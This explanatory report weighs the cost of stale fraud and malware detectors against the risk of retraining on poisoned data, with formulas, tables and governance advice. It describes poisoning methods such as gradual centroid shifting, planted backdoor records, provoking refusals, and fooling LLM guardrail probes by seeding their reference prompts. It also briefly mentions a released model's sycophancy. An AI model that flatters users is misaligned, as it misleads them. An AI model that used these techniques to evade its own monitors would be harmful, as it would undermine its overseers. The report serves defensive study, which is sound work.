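Suppose thieves attempt 4,000 frauds a week, worth $200 each. The old detector misses 620 of them and a new one would miss 600, so a week's delay costs 20 × $200 = $4,000. If the gap widens by another 20 frauds every week, the second week costs $8,000, and a four-week delay costs $40,000 in total. The firm can estimate the gap from its own history by training copies of the detector on data ending at different dates and testing them all on the same recent payments.

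### How fast models go stale

The largest losses are in Android malware detection. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from later years. The detector that did best at the start missed under 2% of malware from its own period, 51% of malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. The false alarm rate stayed below 3% throughout, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have missed the decline.

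Windows malware detectors last longer. In *EMBER2024* (2025), they were still accurate on files that first appeared up to 12 weeks after the training data ended. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested a standard classifier on files from June 2023 to December 2024. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.948 to 0.905.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes closest to measuring the harm from a stale model, because it compares a frozen Windows detector with one retrained every month. Both started with three months of data. In the last two months of the 14-month dataset, the frozen detector missed 3.8% of malware and the retrained one missed 0.5%. The frozen detector's ability to rank malware above harmless files hardly changed, never falling below 0.9986 out of 1, so a firm that monitored only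 this score would have seen almost no harm from staleness. But the frozen detector's alarm threshold, set to give 0.1% false alarms, gave 0.62% in one month, and the detector caught as little as 70% of the malware from families absent from its training data.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) used a public collection of about 590,000 card transactions, training on the earliest 60% and testing on four later periods. A detector that flags unusual payments without learning from fraud labels fell from an F1 score of 0.27 in the first test period to 0.20 in the fourth. The best retrained version scored 0.22 there, so retraining would have recovered less than a third of the fall. A second detector, trained on fraud labels, showed no significant decline. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) considered the same transactions for a study of retraining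 and rejected them. Of 428 fields, 190 had clearly changed by the second half of the data, but the changes did not consistently make a model worse.

This dataset shows that a firm can't infer how much worse a stale model performs from how different the new data looks, but one dataset doesn't show that fraud detectors in general age slowly. The payments firm would have to measure the decline on its own payments repeatedly, since the Android results suggest that a year with little decline is a poor guide to the next.

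### Rules for when to retrain

Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule, and others do so when an alarm shows that the data has changed. Neither approach weighs what retraining costs against what it gains. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over a number of periods as:

total cost = e × N × (sum of the error rates in each period) + c × (number of retrainings)

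Here e is the loss from one wrong prediction, N is the number of predictions per period, and c is the cost of retraining once. They also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile:

retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

T is the number of periods, α is c / (e × N), and L is the most that one extra period of fresh data can change the error rate. If the right-hand side is below 1, the operator should not retrain at all. For the payments firm, counting only frauds, e × N is $200 × 4,000 = $800,000 and L is 20 / 4,000 = 0.005. If retraining costs $10,000, α is 0.0125 and the square root is about 1.6. Retraining can't pay for itself within two weeks, but it may within three. Over a year the limit is 50 retrainings, so it barely restricts a firm that retrains weekly.

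Regol and colleagues choose retraining dates by forecasting the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained. They forecast with a simple regression on when each model is trained, when it will be used, and how much the data has shifted. The operator then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost of retraining now and of waiting. Each estimate is the level that the cost should stay below 95% of the time.

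This method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and almost never when it was high, while a common drift detector retrained about once in both cases. A schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future would have retrained 5.6 times in the low-cost case. On a dataset of possibly fake online reviews, probably the closest of the seven to fraud, the method barely beat the best alternative (0.1293 against 0.1294).

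Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calls the gap between a deployed model and one that never stops learning "learning debt". His rule is to retrain when:

probability that the world has changed > cost of retraining / cost of staying stale

In one example, retraining costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days.

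A second article, Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, gives a slightly different threshold:

cost of needless retraining / (cost of needless retraining + cost of waiting)

If retraining costs $1,000 and waiting costs $4,000, the first formula gives 25% and the second gives 20%. They agree if the second formula uses the cost of waiting minus the cost of retraining, because the operator pays for retraining whether or not the world has changed. Subtracting $1,000 from $4,000 leaves $3,000, and both formulas then give 25%.

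The second article also has a version without a yes-or-no change. The operator runs a shadow model that keeps learning, estimates how much better it will predict than the deployed model over the next period, and retrains when that expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of retraining. In simulations, this rule cost about 20% less than the best fixed schedule. It did worse than CUSUM, an older method that adds up recent shortfalls in prediction and retrains when the total passes a limit. A simpler rule, with a tuned threshold on the learning debt, cost about 32% less than the fixed schedule and 2.5% less than CUSUM. The data was artificial, and the model, unlike a fraud detector, was simple enough for the debt to be calculated exactly.

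Dasari's experiments limited the number of retrainings and kept the old model in service while the new one trained. When conditions changed once, abruptly or gradually, retraining at regular intervals beat two methods that waited for signs of trouble. One of these methods retrained whenever errors rose above a threshold, and it used most of its allowed retrainings in response to random noise before the real change came.

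The delay itself did less harm than one might expect. Lengthening it from 11 records to 520, in a stream of 10,000, lowered the regular schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point after a single change, and by 4.9 points when conditions kept switching back and forth. But Dasari allowed no new retraining to start until the last one had finished, so with one scheduled every 500 records and a delay of 520, the system skipped every second retraining. The payments firm would have the same problem if its checks took eight days and it didn't start a new batch until it had finished the old one.

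### What the rules leave out

These rules count the cost of computation, staff time and disruption. None of the cost formulas has a separate term for the chance that the new data is tainted. Regol and colleagues mention the work of cleaning data and the risk of deploying a new model, but include both in the general cost of retraining. Katz's first article comes a little closer by adding a premium for deployment risk, based on how often past updates made things worse. That premium would reflect some of the accidents the firm had noticed, but not a backdoor nobody found, and it would be the same for a suspicious batch as for an ordinary one.

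In theory, the omission is easy to fix, because Regol and colleagues allow the cost of retraining to vary over time, so an operator could add each batch's risk score to it. Without that addition, the rules can recommend retraining on poisoned data, because they are more likely to recommend it after a sudden change in the data, and poisoning can look like one. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that standard drift detectors cannot distinguish a real change from false data imitating one.

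### How forgetting helps an attacker

A model can avoid most of the harm from going stale by updating on every record as it arrives. With such updates, none of the retraining policies Dasari tested was meaningfully better than never fully retraining. But instant updates leave no time for a gate to check the data, and the model has to forget old data to stay current.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much this helps an attacker. The paper studies a very simple detector of attacks on web servers. The detector represents each request as a point, averages its training points to find the centre of normal traffic, and raises an alarm at any request more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that centre. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius. He sends requests just inside the boundary, on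 the side nearest his target. The detector accepts them as normal and learns from them, so the centre moves towards the target and he can place the next request slightly further out.

Each poisoned point pulls the average by the radius divided by the number of points in memory. If the detector started with n points and remembers everything, the memory grows and each new pull is weaker than the last. After i poisoned points, the shift D, measured in radii, is at most:

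D ≤ ln(1 + i / n), so the attacker needs i ≥ n × (e^D − 1)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the detector keeps only n points' worth of data and forgets the rest, every pull is equally strong:

D = i / n, so the attacker needs i = n × D

The first number grows exponentially with the distance and the second only linearly. With n = 1,000:

| Shift, in radii | Poisoned points if the detector remembers everything | Poisoned points if it remembers 1,000 |
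|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The top row matters most in practice. In Kloft and Laskov's measurements of 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, the centre had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii before the detector accepted the attack. At that distance, unlimited memory makes the attacker's job less than 10% harder. The exponential protection applies to attacks far more unusual than these.

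Both formulas assume that the attacker sends all the new data. If he controls only a share s of it, honest requests keep pulling the centre back, and the average shift can never exceed:

s / (1 − s)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long he continues. With 15%, he can move it by at most 0.18. The 20 attacks would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one of the hardest, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The limit doesn't depend on how much past data the detector keeps, though keeping less lets the attacker reach it sooner. An operator who can cap each source's share of the traffic can therefore use a more up-to-date model without raising the limit.

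The result applies to one simple detector and to attacks that move a boundary gradually. Long memory can even be a disadvantage against a backdoor, because the backdoor's success often depends on the number of poisoned records, which accumulate from week to week. If the payments firm trains only on the past year's data, the thief's $413.27 records eventually drop out.

### Holding data before learning from it

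Kloft and Laskov's protection relies on a side effect of the attack. As the centre moves, some honest requests end up outside the boundary and set off false alarms. If the detector also stops learning from those requests, fewer honest points pull the centre back and the attacker can move it faster. So the operator sets a limit on false alarms and proceeds as follows:

1. Store new data instead of learning from it at once.
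2. Wait until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, for example 24 hours.
3. If the rate is within the limit, let the detector learn from the stored data.
4. If it is over the limit, restore a safe earlier version and switch off learning for a time.

With a false alarm limit a, the most the attacker can achieve on average becomes:

(s + a × (1 − s)) / ((1 − s) × (1 − a))

If the attacker has 5% of the traffic and the false alarm limit is 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, slightly more than the 0.053 above. The earlier figure was calculated on the assumption that the detector would keep learning from every honest request. The false alarm limit gives nearly the same protection without that assumption.

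How long the operator must wait depends on traffic. The detector in the experiments normally raised false alarms on 0.1% of honest requests. Among 500 honest requests, that averages 0.5 false alarms, compared with 2.5 at the 0.5% limit, and the difference is too small to rely on. Among 10,000, the averages are about 10 and 50. A busy site could collect 10,000 requests in minutes.

The payments firm could do something similar by running each new detector alongside the old one for a day and counting the honest payments the new one would have blocked. That should reveal an attack that makes the detector block honest payments, but not the thief's backdoor, which only makes it let more payments through.

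### Waiting for reports and corrections

A hold can also improve the data, because most fraud labels are provisional at first. A payment counts as honest until someone complains. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), an operator can assume card payment labels are known after several days, once customers have had time to react. Labels for insurance claims take months to years, and those for some medical outcomes take years. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a much longer delay for fraud, 30 to 180 days. The two fraud figures may describe different things, since a customer can report a payment long before anyone settles the dispute.

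Suppose 100 frauds in the firm's batch are still labeled "honest", and customers report half of the remaining ones each week. A one-week hold corrects 50 labels, a second week 25 more, and a third about 12. The staleness cost rises from $4,000 for the first week to $8,000 for the second and $12,000 for the third. Each extra week corrects fewer labels and costs more, so a short hold is much easier to justify than a long one.

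Waiting also helps against some poisoning. If the thief plants his $413.27 records by using stolen cards, the cardholders will eventually complain and the labels will change to "fraud". But if he pays himself from accounts he controls, nobody will complain and waiting won't help. Holding back Wikipedia's snapshots until reviewers have checked recent edits also allows time for bad data to be caught.

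Getting labels sooner doesn't always help a retraining policy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and going back to an older model. Faster labels improved its results on some data streams, but on the INSECTS streams its results were much worse with instant labels than with a delay of 800 steps. A firm should therefore test several holding periods on its own past data.

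Instead of occasionally refusing a dataset, the firm could hold all data for at least a week before training on it. It would still retrain every Monday, but each detector would be a week behind. At $4,000 a week, this would cost $208,000 a year, but the weekly loss wouldn't grow as it would if the firm stopped retraining. The same hold might cost very little for a Windows malware detector that stays accurate for 12 weeks. The firm could also hold only the customers' reports, whose labels are the most likely to change, and train on the investigators' records immediately.

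### Provoking refusals

An attacker can try to keep the detector out of date by submitting records that the gate will flag, so that the dataset is refused and retraining is delayed. He doesn't need to get his records past the gate, as he would if he wanted to poison the detector.

Suppose the firm refuses any batch in which it expects at least 100 tainted records, and a thief has found a new way to steal through gift cards. Each Monday he adds 100 crude false reports to the batch. With a cap of five reports per account, he needs 20 accounts. The firm refuses the batch, so the detector isn't trained on the gift card thefts. After eight weeks the staleness cost, growing as before, has reached $144,000. A better filter makes this attack easier because it flags his reports more reliably.

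Kloft and Laskov's protection has the same weakness, since anyone who can push false alarms over the limit can stop the learning. They also describe a related attack, which their analysis does not cover, in which someone sends junk until the false alarms force the operator to turn off the whole system.

Researchers have shown parts of this approach in experiments. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) proposes a defence that looks for the prediction an attacker is trying to change and then removes the attack's influence. The paper also describes how an attacker could turn the defence against its owner by planting data that makes the model more confident in a correct answer, so that the clean-up damages a working model. The experiment is a proof of concept, and the size of the effect would depend on the model and the attack.

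Attackers may also be able to interfere with the signals operators use to decide when to retrain. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that false data can make a model adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to a real one. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructs changes that common drift detectors miss. A firm that retrained only when such a detector raised an alarm could keep using a stale model without knowing it. Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids that problem, though the gate can still refuse any data that arrives.

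The firm can make refusals less useful to the thief by refusing less data at a time. If it drops only the flagged reports, or at worst all the customers' reports, it can still retrain on the 7,000 records from its investigators and the bank. The thief then gains only if customers alone would have noticed the new fraud. The firm can also set a maximum age for the detector, after which a person must examine the refused batches and decide what to use. It should not admit the next batch automatically, because a thief who knew the rule would provoke refusals until the deadline and then submit the poisoned data he wanted the detector trained on.

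## Where to set the threshold

The payments firm can lose money by admitting a batch or by refusing one, so its threshold should depend on how the two losses compare. Let S be the staleness cost of refusing this week's batch, L the batch's severity, and p the probability, after all the checks, that it is tainted.

If the firm refuses the batch, it pays S whether or not the batch was tainted, because the old detector stays in service either way. If it admits the batch, it pays L with probability p. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

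p × L > S, or equivalently p > S / L

Since p × L is the risk score, the threshold on the risk score is simply the cost of refusing.

Suppose fraud is changing quickly, so that a week's delay costs the firm $20,000, and a tainted batch would cost it $500,000. The threshold is then 20,000 / 500,000 = 4%. With the earlier estimates of $4,000 and $400,000, it would be 1%, because a firm that loses less by waiting can be stricter.

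Brom and Weigang prove the same rule for software that either acts on a model's answer or sends it to a person. A review costs the same whether or not the answer was right, as a refusal does here. If a review costs 20 and a wrong action costs 500, the software should act alone only when its confidence is above 96%. The proof assumes well-calibrated probabilities, and they advise getting the probabilities right before bringing in the costs. A firm that raised p to be safe would count the large loss twice, since L already includes it.

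If a batch could be tainted in several ways, the firm should compare the total risk with S. The batch described earlier that might contain a formatting fault or a backdoor had a total risk of $10,400, so the firm should admit it when refusing costs $20,000.

Refusing part of a batch usually costs less than refusing all of it, so the threshold for a part can be lower. If dropping only the customers' reports would cost $5,000 in staleness, and tainted reports could still cause the full $500,000 loss, the firm should drop the customers' reports when the chance that they are tainted exceeds 1%.

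### The fraud detector at three settings

To estimate what a real check would save, suppose that 2% of the firm's weekly batches are tainted and that the check performs as well as the auditing agent Egler and colleagues tested on fine-tuned language models. With all its tools, that agent caught 6.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0%, 56.2% at 1% and 60.1% at 5%. Nobody has measured such an agent on a fraud detector, so these rates are only illustrative.

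With r for the share of batches that are tainted, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

weekly cost = r × (1 − d) × L + [r × d + (1 − r) × f] × S

The first term is the loss from tainted batches that the gate accepts, and the second is the loss from the model becoming stale because of all refusals, correct or incorrect.

| Policy | Loss from tainted batches | Cost of refusals | Total per week | Chance of admitting a tainted batch within a year |
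|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 65% |
| 0% false positives | $9,380 | $20 | $9,400 | 63% |
| 1% false positives | $4,380 | $420 | $4,800 | 37% |
| 5% false positives | $3,990 | $1,220 | $5,210 | 34% |
| Refuse everything | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 0% |

The 1% setting costs the least, half as much as having no gate. The 5% setting costs more because it stops another 3.9% of the tainted batches and another 4% of the clean ones. Clean batches are 49 times as common as tainted ones, so about 2% of the extra batches stopped are tainted. That share is below the 4% threshold, so the firm should admit these extra batches.

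The firm could easily miss this if it looked at all the batches the 5% setting stops. About 20% of those are tainted, which seems to justify the refusals, but the 1% setting would have stopped most of the tainted ones.

Even at the cheapest threshold setting, the firm admits a tainted batch in 0.876% of weeks, so its chance of admitting at least one in 52 weeks is 1 − (1 − 0.00876)^52, or about 37%. The firm would still need staged release and rollback.

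The 1% false positive rate comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, but an error in that estimate would not matter much. If the true rate at that setting were 5%, the weekly cost would rise from $4,800 to $5,580. If attackers learned to avoid the agent and its detection rate fell to 20%, the cost would rise to $8,280. The firm should therefore put more effort into testing the detection rate.

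### What moves the answer

The next table keeps S at $20,000 and varies the other two inputs. It leaves out the 0% setting, which is never the cheapest in these cases.

| Share of batches tainted | L | S / L | No gate | 1% setting | 5% setting | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | 20% | $2,000 | $1,300 | $2,020 | $20,000 |
| 2% | $500,000 | 4% | $10,000 | $4,800 | $5,210 | $20,000 |
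| 2% | $2,000,000 | 1% | $40,000 | $17,940 | $17,180 | $20,000 |
| 2% | $5,000,000 | 0.4% | $100,000 | $44,220 | $41,120 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | 4% | $500 | $430 | $1,210 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | 4% | $25,000 | $11,700 | $11,530 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | 4% | $50,000 | $23,200 | $22,050 | $20,000 |

The firm needs only a rough estimate of L. If 2% of batches are tainted, the 1% setting is the cheapest of these policies for any L between about $40,000 and $1,000,000. The 5% setting is cheapest from there to about $2,350,000. Above that, the check is too weak to justify admitting any batch, at least for the first week.

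The probability that a batch with a given score is tainted depends on the share of all batches that are tainted, even though that share does not appear in S / L. If 2% of all batches are tainted, about half of the batches that the auditor scores at 9 are tainted. If only 0.1% are, about 5% of the batches scored at 9 are tainted, which is barely above the threshold. A firm that copied another company's cut-off score could therefore be far too strict or too lenient, even if the two had identical costs.

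### Quarantine as a third choice

Let c be the cost of investigating a quarantined batch, including the cost of the model going stale during the investigation. If staleness costs $20,000 a week, a one-day delay costs about $2,900, and the investigator's pay might bring c to $4,000.

If the check never made mistakes, finding a tainted batch that the firm would have admitted would save L − S, and clearing a clean batch that it would have refused would save S. Checking is then worthwhile in these cases:

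- The firm would otherwise admit the batch, and c < p × (L − S).
- The firm would otherwise refuse the batch, and c < (1 − p) × S.

With the figures above, the firm should quarantine any batch whose chance of taint is between 0.8% and 80%. The saving is greatest at 4%, where admitting and refusing cost the same. But real checks are imperfect, and the range shrinks quickly as their error rate rises.

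| Tainted batches the check catches | Clean batches it wrongly stops | Quarantine when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.8% and 80% |
| 70% | 5% | 1.5% and 9.2% |
| 30% | 5% | 3.4% and 4.2% |

A formatting fault is easy to confirm by calling the bank, so quarantine suits it. A backdoor may be closer to the case in the last row, where further investigation is rarely worth the delay.

With a check that catches 70%, the auditor's scores lead to all three decisions. The firm should refuse batches that the 1% setting stops, since 53% of them are tainted. It should quarantine batches that only the 5% setting stops, since 2% of them are tainted. It should admit the rest, about 0.85% of which are tainted.

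This would cut the weekly cost by only about $60, from $4,800 to $4,740. Most of the remaining loss comes from tainted batches with low scores, which never go to quarantine. The saving would be smaller still if the second check tended to miss the same problems as the auditor, for example because it used the same test payments.

Brom and Weigang suggest judging such a change by counting the extra reviews needed for each error avoided. Here the firm would investigate about 73 batches for each tainted one it kept out. The investigations would cost $293,000 at $4,000 each, and the resulting refusals would cost another $92,000. The total of $385,000 is less than the $500,000 loss, so quarantine just pays for itself.

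### When refusals follow one another

So far S has been the cost of the first refusal. If staleness grows at a steady rate, as before, a second refusal in a row costs $40,000 and a third costs $60,000, so the threshold rises from 4% to 8% and then 12%. A batch with a 6% chance of taint is worth refusing if last week's batch went into training, but worth admitting if the firm refused last week's.

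If the threshold stayed at 4%, the gate would become stricter than the costs justify as the detector aged. In the fourth week, it would refuse a batch with a 10% chance of being tainted, even though refusing the batch would cost $80,000 in staleness and accepting it would carry an expected loss of only $50,000.

Raising the threshold helps a thief who provokes refusals and then submits poisoned data. But several suspicious batches in a row are evidence of an attack or a lasting fault, so the firm should also raise its estimate of p for the next batch instead of scoring each batch independently.

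Applying the rule one week at a time can also be too cautious. Suppose L is $5,000,000 and each batch has a 0.85% chance of taint after screening, so admitting one costs $42,500 on average. The rule refuses the first batch at a cost of $20,000, refuses the second at $40,000, and admits the third because refusing it would cost $60,000. This averages about $34,200 a week, whereas admitting every second batch would average $31,250.

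The firm waits too long under this rule because the rule ignores how a refusal this week raises the loss from refusing again next week. Katz acknowledges the same limitation in his retraining rule, which looks only one period ahead. When refusals are rare, the error is small because the firm will probably admit the next batch anyway.

### A fixed false-alarm budget

Many operators decide what share of clean data they are willing to refuse, such as 1%, and set the threshold to match, without estimating any losses.

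The firm can measure the false positive rate on clean data, without examples of attacks, and can set the allowed rate to match the number of alarms its investigators can handle. In the table above, the 1% setting was the cheapest policy or within 5% of the cheapest in five of the seven cases. An operator with no good estimate of L or the taint rate could reasonably start with 1%.

The weakness is that the budget stays the same whatever is at stake. The film recommender would lose only $2,000 from a tainted batch. If a week's staleness cost the site more than that, S / L would be above 100% and no refusal would be worthwhile, but a 1% budget would still stop some clean batches. If L were $5,000,000, the same budget would cost more than twice as much as refusing everything for the first week.

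A firm with one batch a week would also take too long to measure a small error rate for whole batches. Brom and Weigang calculate how many correct decisions a gate must make before a firm can promise a given accuracy with 95% credibility. To promise that 95% of the batches it admits are clean, the payments firm would need at least 58 admitted batches, all of them clean, which takes just over a year. To promise 99%, it would need 298, or nearly six years of weekly batches. A 1% false-alarm budget for batches is hard to verify for much the same reason.

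The budget works better for record filters. The firm in the earlier example receives about 9,900 clean records a week, so it can soon tell whether a filter is stopping 1% or 2% of them.

### A limit on the worst case

If the possible harm has no reasonable upper limit, S / L approaches zero and the rule refuses everything. An operator might instead set a maximum chance of disaster, for example a 1% chance per year of admitting a tainted batch, which is about 0.019% per week. If 2% of batches are tainted, the gate would have to catch about 99% of them, but the auditing agent catches 56%.

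A stricter cut-off won't close that gap unless the firm refuses nearly everything. The firm would need to reduce the chance that data is tainted before it reaches the gate, for example by training only on its investigators' records, or reduce what the detector can do without human approval. Even when no threshold meets the limit, the limit can still show that the firm has to change something else.

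If the taint rate is unknown and an attacker could taint every batch, a firm that planned only for the worst case would never retrain, because refusing caps each week's loss at S. It is more practical to plan for the highest plausible rate, which was 5.5% in the earlier example of 3 tainted batches in 156. At that rate, the 5% setting costs $12,580 a week and the 1% setting costs $12,850, so the 5% setting saves $270. If the rate were 2%, the 5% setting would cost $410 a week more than the 1% setting. The record gives little reason to prefer either setting.

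A worst-case limit is most useful for a few outcomes that the firm refuses to trade against money. For example, the firm could reject any new detector that approves even one of the 200 test payments made with cards already reported stolen, whatever the staleness cost. It could apply such tests first and then use S / L for the losses it can price, though the $413.27 backdoor would still get through both.

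### Checking the threshold after every update

The firm may decide to refuse batches with more than a 4% chance of taint, but its software applies a cut-off to a score. If the scoring model changes, the same score can correspond to a different chance of taint.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this for guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or its threshold.

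In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test, the share of harmful prompts caught instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. A retraining gate would refuse good data if it had the first problem and admit bad data if it had the second.

As with the frozen Windows malware detector, the problem did not show up in a ranking score. AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

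Eight of the ten increases were in the first group of nine tests, which mostly compared a raw language model with a version trained to follow instructions. Only three of the nine tests on later updates showed a large change in either direction, so a routine update may often be harmless. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, which could explain part of the gap.

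The results are for prompts, not training data, but some of the methods described earlier could have the same problem. Persona vectors, for example, score a dataset using the activations of the model that the operator is about to retrain. Each admitted batch changes that model, which may change the next batch's scores. The payments firm's likelihood filter trains a fresh model every week, so its scores can shift too.

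Shire and Kim's remedy requires no new labels. The operator keeps 1,000 harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model and counts how many the probe flags. If the share has changed, the operator uses the same prompts to set a new threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. It did not always restore the old detection rate, which the operator has to test separately with known harmful examples.

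A general test for change is less useful here. When Shire and Kim ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores, it flagged nearly half of the cases in which the false positive rate had not changed much. A check that estimated the false positive rate directly cleared 90% of those cases and caught 92% of the damaging ones.

An attacker who can alter the stored prompts can disable the probe at the next reset. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. Ten planted prompts with very high scores raise the threshold above almost all the other scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts this way, the reset probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The payments firm should therefore keep its reference records in a fixed snapshot that neither suppliers nor the retraining pipeline can change.

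Brom and Weigang studied thresholds under a different kind of change, in which the incoming questions or the correct answers shift. They used data streams of 9,000 items each. The software was supposed to be right at least 95% of the time when it acted alone, and they checked this in blocks of 500 items after the change began.

| Policy | Blocks below 95% after new topics appeared | Blocks below 95% after some labels swapped meaning |
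|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 items | 83% | 62% |
| Reset the threshold for every block | 37% | 21% |

Resetting the threshold helped more than retraining did, though it still often missed the target. It also needed many more human labels, 302 and 572 per 1,000 items in the two cases, compared with 110 and 133 for a method that retrained only when there was evidence of harm. When the change did not hurt the model, neither helped much. Brom and Weigang had not planned the comparison that favours frequent resets, and frequent resetting had come last when they tuned the methods on shorter streams, so the result needs repeating.

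They also found that a threshold may not transfer from one kind of data to another. A threshold they set on English text for a 95% target met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. A threshold that the payments firm has tested on the bank's files may also fail on customers' reports.

After each release, it would be sensible for the firm to rescore its protected clean records and a set of planted poisoned records, then reset the cut-off if either rate has moved. It should also update S and L, since the losses from delay and from tainted data both grow as the detector handles more payments.

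### Who sets the threshold and who may override it

Statistics can turn S and L into a threshold, but someone has to decide how much a blocked rent payment matters compared with a missed fraud. Brom and Weigang write that "which error is worse is not a statistical question", and that whoever is accountable for the process has to help settle it. If the modelling team at the payments firm controlled both figures, it could justify almost any release, so the fraud department could estimate L and the modelling team S, with a senior manager responsible for both.

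Medical device regulation offers a model for settling such questions in advance. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the final version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. In such a plan, the maker of an AI-enabled device describes the changes it expects to make. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should also explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce those changes, and assess their impact.

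Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Other changes can still require one. For example, a maker could plan to retrain a scan-reading model on new images and state the test results that every new version must achieve. It could then decide for itself whether to use each dataset, but it would probably have to go back to the FDA to lower the required results.

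This arrangement suits a retraining gate because the company and an outside reviewer agree on the rule before anybody has a particular batch they want to use. The maker still has to decide where the threshold belongs, though, and a pass mark chosen in advance can become outdated as the costs change. The payments firm could get most of the benefit by having its risk committee approve the formula for the threshold and the method for updating S and L, instead of a fixed percentage.

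Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, with no numerical thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning in service, providers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs affect its later inputs. They must also take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate".

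*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Weekly retraining of an unchanged design probably wouldn't count as such a change, even though poisoned data could enter during retraining. The regulation also lets some products meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

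Technical standards may eventually make "appropriate" more precise. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, according to the updated briefing *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity rules. For now, a provider has to choose and defend its own threshold. The payments firm may never face this duty, since the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

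People will sometimes need to overrule the gate. An investigator may know that a strange batch reflects a real crime wave, or that an ordinary-looking one came from a supplier that had a break-in. Stopping a batch for a day costs the payments firm about $2,900, so it could let any investigator do so. OpenAI's sycophancy case, in which testers' doubts did not stop the release, is another reason to make stopping easy. Admitting a batch that the gate refused could cost $500,000, so two people should have to approve it, at least one of them from outside the modelling team.

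Anyone who wants to override a refusal should have to say which estimate is wrong, and the refusal should stand if they can't. Suppose the gate refuses a batch with a 10% chance of taint. Admitting it makes sense only if p is actually below 4%, L is below $200,000, or S is above $50,000. Someone who argues that the new detector is urgent is disputing S, and the firm can compare their claim with the measured cost of earlier delays.

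The firm should also record what happens after each override. If it admits 20 refused batches over several years and finds no harm from any of them, its estimates of p are probably too high for batches like those. Finding no harm in 20 batches is much weaker evidence when the suspected risk is a backdoor.
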